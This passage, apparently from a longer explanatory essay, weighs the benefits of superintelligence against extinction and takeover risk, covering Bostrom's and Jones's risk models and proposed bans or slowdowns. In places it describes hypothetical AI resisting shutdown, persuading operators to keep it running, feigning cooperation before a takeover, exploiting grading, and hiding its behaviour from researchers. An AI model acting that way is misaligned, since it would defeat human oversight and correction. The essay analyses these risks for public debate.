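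Amodei replies that research can change the costs. If better technology cut the cost in this example from 10 to 0.5, each country would gain by acting alone and wouldn't need to be persuaded. He expects AI to improve clean energy and carbon removal enough to make many objections to climate action irrelevant. Solar panels already have this effect where they cost less than coal.

The reply works only where cost is the main obstacle. People have had an effective polio vaccine since the 1950s, yet polio survives in a few places where war or distrust keeps vaccinators away. A malaria vaccine that worked after a single dose would be much easier to distribute, as Amodei points out, but people would still have to agree to take it. He also sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour peace or democracy, since it could help both sides in a conflict.

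A superintelligence might overcome disagreement by persuading people, for example by talking every government into a climate treaty. But it could presumably also talk its operators into leaving it switched on, so the same ability that brings this benefit would make the machine hard to control.

The paper is less convincing about what AI can do. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 have weakened its argument that skill with language is unlikely to develop into scientific creativity. Its warning about timing is stronger. Some people propose expanding AI as fast as possible, despite the energy it uses, in the hope that superintelligence will solve climate change. The paper argues that this risk is unacceptable, because the expansion would certainly produce emissions but might not produce a solution.

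### Which benefits need superintelligence

Some benefits are available without superintelligence. The system in the Swedish trial only reads breast scans. AlphaFold, which won its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, predicts the shapes of proteins, a task that doesn't require a plan to stay switched on. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of experts who expect AI to speed up science and economic growth greatly without fundamentally changing civilisation. If these experts are right, much of what people hope for from superintelligence could come from less capable systems.

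Other goals, such as stopping ageing, may need a system with a much broader understanding of biology. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a way to build one, called *Scientist AI*, which would be designed to model the world without acting in it. One part would form theories to explain the available data, another would use them to answer questions, and each would give the uncertainty of its results. *Scientist AI* would have no goals of its own, so it should have no reason to protect itself. It could also guard other systems by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance was too high.

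Amodei's account suggests that a Scientist AI would be slower than a fully autonomous one, because it would leave the experiments to people. He expects the largest gains from a "virtual biologist" that runs experiments as well as suggesting them. But the difference might be small while trials remain slow. Suppose that discovering a drug now takes five years and testing it takes seven and a half. If a fully autonomous AI cut discovery to one month, the drug would reach patients after about 7.6 years. If a Scientist AI and a human laboratory needed a year, it would take 8.5. The autonomous AI would save about 4.9 years compared with today, and the Scientist AI would save four without acting autonomously. Autonomy would make more difference if regulators shortened the trials, or if discovery required thousands of experiments in a row.

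High intelligence may also require autonomy. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett to argue that it does, because solving problems that people have failed to solve requires the freedom to choose new goals. If so, a Scientist AI would either fall short of superintelligence or develop goals after all. Its users could also give it goals by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve something and letting a program carry out the answer. The design would therefore need rules about its use, which a company racing its rivals might not follow.

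The hopeful predictions assume that the machine will do what people want. Altman's plan for a good outcome starts with solving the alignment problem, which he defines as guaranteeing that AI acts on what people collectively want over the long term. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that Altman's essay still tries to convince readers that everything will be fine, when by default it will not be. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei describes his own earlier essay as the dream of a civilisation in which "the risks had been addressed", and in September 2026 he called for AI development to slow down, as CBS News reported. A superintelligence that nobody could control might know how to cure cancer, but it would help patients only if it had some reason to.

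## Weighing the danger against the benefits

Whether people should fear superintelligence depends on three questions: whether the danger is real and serious, how likely it is, and what to do about it. Answering one does not settle the others. A person might think extinction is possible but too unlikely to justify giving up the benefits of superintelligence. Someone who thinks extinction is quite likely might still oppose a ban because they expect other countries to ignore it.

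### Whether an unstoppable machine would bring catastrophe

The harm premise is that a superintelligence nobody could stop would probably bring catastrophe. The usual argument is that a machine with almost any ambitious goal could use more energy, materials and land, which people need to live. If its goal gave people no weight, it would have no reason to leave them enough. It could harm them without disliking them, just as the builders of a reservoir can flood a valley without disliking the animals that live there.

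Experts who expect this outcome disagree about how it would happen. Amadori and colleagues report that some imagine a single machine that seems cooperative and then suddenly takes over. Others imagine AI systems gradually replacing people in every economic, political and social role.

Sienicki and Sienicki separate three outcomes that people often treat as one. In extinction, every human dies. In irreversible collapse, some people survive but can never rebuild a civilisation with a worthwhile future. In permanent disempowerment, people may live comfortably but have permanently lost any real influence over the future.

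Extinction is the hardest of these outcomes to establish. People live all over the world in very different conditions, so even an unprecedented disaster could leave survivors who adapt. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why every attempt to intervene, survive and recover would fail, not just show that AI can do serious damage.

Disempowerment requires much less. If a machine plans better than everyone and nobody can stop it, people have already lost the final say over anything that affects its goals. They might still be happy, like chimpanzees in a well-run reserve, but only as long as the arrangement served those goals.

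An unstoppable machine could be harmless. If its only goal were to keep a railway running on time, it might block every attempt to switch it off and otherwise leave people alone. But even a modest goal can justify unlimited precautions. If the goal were to be as sure as possible that no train would ever be late, the machine could gain a little more certainty by taking over the power grid, and still more by taking over the government that regulates the grid. A machine with a target of 99 per cent punctuality would have far less reason to take over either.

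In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers it far from certain that a machine with the wrong goals would kill everyone. Even a trace of concern for people might be enough for it to spare them. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so a machine that could collect the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving people the Earth's share. But a machine with no such concern would not give up even that much, and a machine that started out on Earth would need the Earth's resources first. The harm premise is therefore easier to defend if "catastrophe" includes a lasting loss of control than if it means extinction.

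### How probable people think it is

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* that Hinton puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity in the coming decades at 10 to 20 per cent. In September 2026 Anthropic's head of alignment science put it at more than 10 per cent within the next decade. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* adds that a colleague had just resigned over similar concerns.

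Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has become more alarmed. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted him in September as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". In November, Forbes Australia reported, he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worried that training rewards models for high scores instead of real help, and that they are learning to exploit the grading. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, one of the researchers who named corrigibility, go further and treat disaster as almost certain in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

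These estimates are hard to compare because they concern different events. Hinton's is about extinction over several decades, whereas Christiano's is about a takeover within three years, which some or all people might survive. Someone could put the chance of a takeover at 30 per cent and the chance of extinction at 5 per cent without contradiction.

Estimates of the risk also have very little data behind them. Shendruk (2026) objects in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that a figure such as 10 per cent sounds scientific and lends authority to a claim that no data support. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, called Hinton's figure "not grounded on science". They are right that nobody can work out the probability by counting past cases, since no superintelligence has ever existed. An estimate has to rest on a chain of judgments about the premises, and small changes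 in those judgments greatly alter the result. But the same lack of data also undermines any certainty that the risk is close to zero.

Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. He said nobody would board a bus if told it had a 10 per cent chance of crashing. The comparison is persuasive because someone who refuses the bus can take another and loses little. But someone escaping a forest fire might sensibly board the same bus. Even people who accept Hinton's number therefore need to know what they would give up by forgoing superintelligent AI.

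Surveys show that the worry has spread, but not that it is justified. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. That policy view is compatible with many different estimates of the risk. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent might still want to slow down, while one who puts it at 20 per cent might not, if slowing down would let someone more reckless take the lead. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of Americans polled in September saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. The poll followed prominent warnings from the industry, so it partly measured how many people had heard them.

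Many people who doubt that AI will cause human extinction fear other harms from it. Ganascia thinks dependence on AI is a more concrete danger than a machine with a will of its own. According to Amadori and colleagues, experts who expect AI to leave civilisation basically intact still worry about extreme concentrations of power and mass manipulation. If these sceptics are right, a law aimed only at superintelligence would not prevent most of the harm.

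### Where optimists and pessimists part

Koçak and colleagues investigated which premises divide the two sides. They used language models to extract 209 conclusions about existential risk from interviews on Fridman's podcast, then compared each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one. When two conclusions conflicted, they used the models to identify the root disagreements, those that did not depend on any other. On average, 40 per cent of the root disagreements concerned what causes what, 26 per cent forecasts, 19 per cent present facts, and 11 per cent values.

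Twelve speakers argued that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that left no place for humans, a leading argument among the pessimists. Ten optimists argued that there was no credible path to superintelligence in the near future. Both could be right, in which case the danger would be real but distant. However, the interviews ran from 2018 to March 2026, before AI settled several famous problems in mathematics, so the optimists' forecast looks weaker now than when most of them made it. Other optimists argued that AI lacks dangerous drives because people design it and it did not evolve. This denies the motive premise, but it does not answer Omohundro's point that a goal could give an AI a reason to resist without any drive.

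LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether people could recover from early failures. LeCun is hopeful because he expects everyone to have a personal AI assistant that blocks manipulation by other AI systems, much as a filter blocks spam. He also expects breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead.

More evidence could narrow this kind of disagreement. Researchers can test whether assistants resist manipulation and whether ability grows gradually. But the only way to test directly whether people would recover from losing control of a superintelligence is to build one and lose control of it. The study also examined why speakers think the danger is large or small. How much danger they would accept for a given benefit is a separate question, and it depends much more on values.

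### When a gamble is worth taking

A simple sum shows what the choice depends on. Suppose that superintelligence would bring a gain *G* if it went well and a loss *L* if it ended in catastrophe, both measured against never building it. If the chance of catastrophe is *p*, building it is worth, on average,

(1 − p)G − pL

This is positive, so that building beats never building, when

p < G / (G + L)

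If G is 10 and L is 100, the limit is 10/110, or about 9 per cent. Hinton's estimate would be above it. If L is 1,000, the limit falls to about 1 per cent. People who agree about the probability can therefore disagree about whether to build superintelligent AI, because they value the outcomes differently.

People can also wait, and waiting may be best even when building now beats never building. Suppose that the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent now, and that some years of safety research would reduce it to 3 per cent but cost a tenth of the benefits. The two options are then worth:

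Building now: 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5

Waiting: 0.97 × 9 − 0.03 × 100 = 5.73

More generally, if waiting reduces the chance from *p* to *p′* and costs *D* of the gain, it is better when

(p − p′)(G + L) > (1 − p′)D

The left side is the value of the risk removed and the right side is the expected value of the benefits lost. In the example they are 2.2 and 0.97.

If superintelligence would protect people from other dangers, delaying it also leaves them exposed to those dangers for longer. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, gives the examples of synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology. Delay tends to lower the total risk if the risk from AI is large compared with all the other risks combined, and to raise it if the risk from AI is comparatively small.

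### Growth against survival

*The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, replaces G and L with quantities that economists can partly measure. In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year, five times the usual American rate, but each year of using it carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. Jones says he made up the risk figure. To compare growth with death, he uses standard estimates of how much people value their lives. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year and values a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times as much.

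One more year of AI therefore carries a 1 per cent chance of losing something worth six times annual consumption, equivalent to losing 6 per cent of consumption. It also brings growth of 10 per cent, so it is worth having. But the 1 per cent risk is a made-up number, and if it is doubled to 2 per cent, the equivalent loss is 12 per cent and people should stop at once.

As people get richer, they would give up more years' consumption to save a year of life. In the model, they should keep using AI until

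value of a year of life ÷ annual consumption = growth rate ÷ annual risk

With growth of 10 per cent a year and a risk of 1 per cent a year, they should stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. How soon this happens depends on how much extra consumption adds to their well-being. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount, they should use AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have run a 4 per cent risk.

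In Jones's second model, people take the whole risk once, when they adopt the technology. He also lets AI halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and considers an extreme singularity in which consumption immediately becomes infinite. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| What each doubling of consumption adds | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer life | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer life |
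|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost as much as the one before | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Half as much as the one before | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| A quarter as much as the one before | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

In the top row, people would accept almost certain extinction in exchange for unlimited wealth, a kind of result Jones finds unappealing. In the other rows, even infinite wealth justifies little risk, because there is a limit to how much it can improve a life. Longer life makes a far greater difference, because extinction and ordinary death both take away years of life, so a lower death rate directly offsets a risk of extinction.

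In the figures for longer life, Jones assumes that the death rate would never fall without AI. If ordinary medicine could halve it within a few decades, AI would only make that happen sooner, and people should accept less risk from AI. Jones also leaves safety research out of the model, but notes that it may be best to delay using AI until the risk is lower.

### Bostrom's sums about timing

Bostrom's 2026 paper centres on longer life and considers only the interests of people already alive. He prefers to compare developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because people will die anyway if superintelligence is not developed.

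People alive today have on average about 40 years left. If superintelligence permanently gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. With a chance *p* of killing everyone immediately, launching it would lengthen the average remaining life if

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *p* below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to each life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

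The higher limit depends on valuing every year equally. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. His later models allow for this reluctance, but only slightly. Someone who thought 1,400 years only twice as good as 40 would have a limit of 50 per cent.

Bostrom then considers delaying superintelligence while safety research reduces the risk. The next table, from the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, shows the delay that produces the longest average life.

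| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long wait is unnecessary if research reduces the risk very quickly, and pointless if research is very slow, unless the risk is extremely high. In between, the best delay depends on whether a year of research removes more risk than a year of waiting adds. If people have an average of 40 years left, their chance of dying each year is 2.5 per cent in this model. With a starting risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth a year, the first year of waiting removes about two percentage points. It also adds about two points to the risk of death, rather than 2.5,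 because a fifth of the people who die while waiting would have died in the launch anyway. The two effects roughly cancel out, so the best delay is short.

But an annual death rate of 2.5 per cent is too high for the near future. Bostrom says that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75 per cent of the people now alive. The model spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people are decades from the ages at which death becomes likely. At the real death rate, the same research would justify waiting several years instead of eight months.

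The results also change if people care more about the near future than the distant one. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, launching immediately is best when every year counts equally. When each year counts 3 per cent less than the one before, the best delay is 29 years.

Bostrom expects research to progress fastest once people have a system capable of superintelligence, because they could then study it directly and use its help. In many of his later models, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The plan assumes that people could study the machine without losing control of it and that it would not hide how it would behave once free. If the capability premise is even roughly right, the pause would be dangerous because safety would depend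 on containment.

### Future generations and consent

Bostrom counts only people who have already been born, and says he would not argue that this is the right view all things considered. Including future people changes how much is lost by waiting. Many people now alive would die because of a year's delay, but humanity would lose its future only if something else caused extinction in that year.

Suppose that other dangers carry a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year and that a safe superintelligence would end them. The best delay for humanity's survival is then the one that makes

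e^(−0.001t) × (1 − chance of catastrophe at launch)

as large as possible, where *t* is the delay in years. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth a year, the answer is about 29 years. In Bostrom's table, the same research justifies eight months. The figure of 0.1 per cent is only an illustration, but the gap would remain large for any figure far below the ordinary death rate.

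One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that earlier generations, reasoning in this way, would have risked everything on slim chances of immortality and probably driven humanity extinct. Another replied that most people care much more about their living relatives than distant descendants, and cited a survey in which participants, when asked directly, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. The reply shows that concern for future people may be weak, but the model gives them no weight at all, and few parents would be indifferent to the world ending just after their children had died of old age.

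Jones points out that his model also assumes a 10 per cent chance of extinction is as bad as the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, since each person faces the same risk either way. Many people think extinction is worse, and anyone who agrees should accept less risk than his table allows.

Consent is a separate problem. A patient decides whether to have surgery, but a company that launched a superintelligence would be deciding for eight billion people, most of whom had not agreed. When a reader raised this, Bostrom replied that working out the trade-offs can inform the choice, whoever ought to make it. That is fair, but the moral problem remains because the interests of those affected conflict. By his own account, people who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch than people who are young and comfortable, who have more to lose. A high average life expectancy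 would not compensate a healthy child who died because others chose to take the risk.

Some critics object to the paper's direction as well as its assumptions. In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström called the paper an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He objected even though, at 58, he had more to gain from an early launch than most people alive. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

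### Ban, slow down or proceed

The case for banning superintelligence is strongest if nobody knows how to control it. A ban is the only protection that does not depend on outwitting the machine, because it would keep the machine from being built. People could still have many of the benefits, since less capable AI can read scans and help design drugs. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI. According to the magazine Reason, the bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI. Reason's main objection was that the list of traits would cover AI systems already in use. In November, Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, which is aimed more directly at preventing an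 intelligence explosion.

Because a national ban would not bind other countries, Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban that also covers the necessary computing infrastructure and research into better algorithms. Bostrom fears that a ban could drive the work into secret programmes or towards less cooperative states, and that enforcing it everywhere could require dangerously strong political control. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the ban, progress after it ended could be sudden, leaving people no chance to practise on weaker systems. He also worries that a temporary ban could become permanent. Supporters can answer that these drawbacks should be weighed against the chance of catastrophe, and that on Yudkowsky and Soares's estimate of that chance, almost any of them would be worth accepting.

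Someone who thinks the risk is substantial but expects research to reduce it would naturally favour slowing down. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September 2026, and that Altman and Elon Musk supported him. A month later, according to Constantin, Hinton, Bengio and about 400 other scientists called for a global organisation that would write rules for containing AI models with hacking abilities and record every escape. These records would provide some of the evidence that current estimates lack.

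Companies could slow down without a law, but each would risk losing customers to the others. Bostrom thinks a company with a clear lead could safely use it to take extra precautions, though he notes that any lead is now only a few months. Rivals would need an agreement to gain more time. He suggests that the United States and China might suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors confirm that their biggest AI centres were idle. Pausing too early could backfire, because people might decide the pause had been pointless and refuse a later, more necessary one.

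Congress showed little sign of acting in September. Stanciuc quotes Senator Mark Warner as saying, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." Waiting for such a moment may work for dangers people can recover from. But if Yampolskiy is right that the first serious failure could be the last, Congress might act too late.

The best argument for proceeding is that people would also die because of delay. If a safe superintelligence could prevent most deaths, tens of millions of people it could have saved would die each year without it, and for them the loss would be as irreversible as extinction. Huang adds that the pessimists have a poor record, saying of Hinton, "All of his predictions have been wrong." Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, argued in a 2025 letter for giving everyone a personal superintelligence to pursue their own goals, instead of letting a central authority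 direct it. This could prevent one company or government from gaining too much power, but it would require many more machines to stay safe, and it would depend on each one serving its owner.

Failed predictions are a reason to distrust a forecaster's dates, but they are weak evidence about a machine nobody has built. Huang's company also sells the chips that AI developers need, so it would lose business if they slowed down. But he has also said that laboratories that lack control of their AI should not release it. Amodei could accept that rule too, so much of their disagreement is about whether developers have enough control now and who should judge. A company that judged for itself would get much of the gain from an early launch but bear only a small part of the loss if it were wrong.
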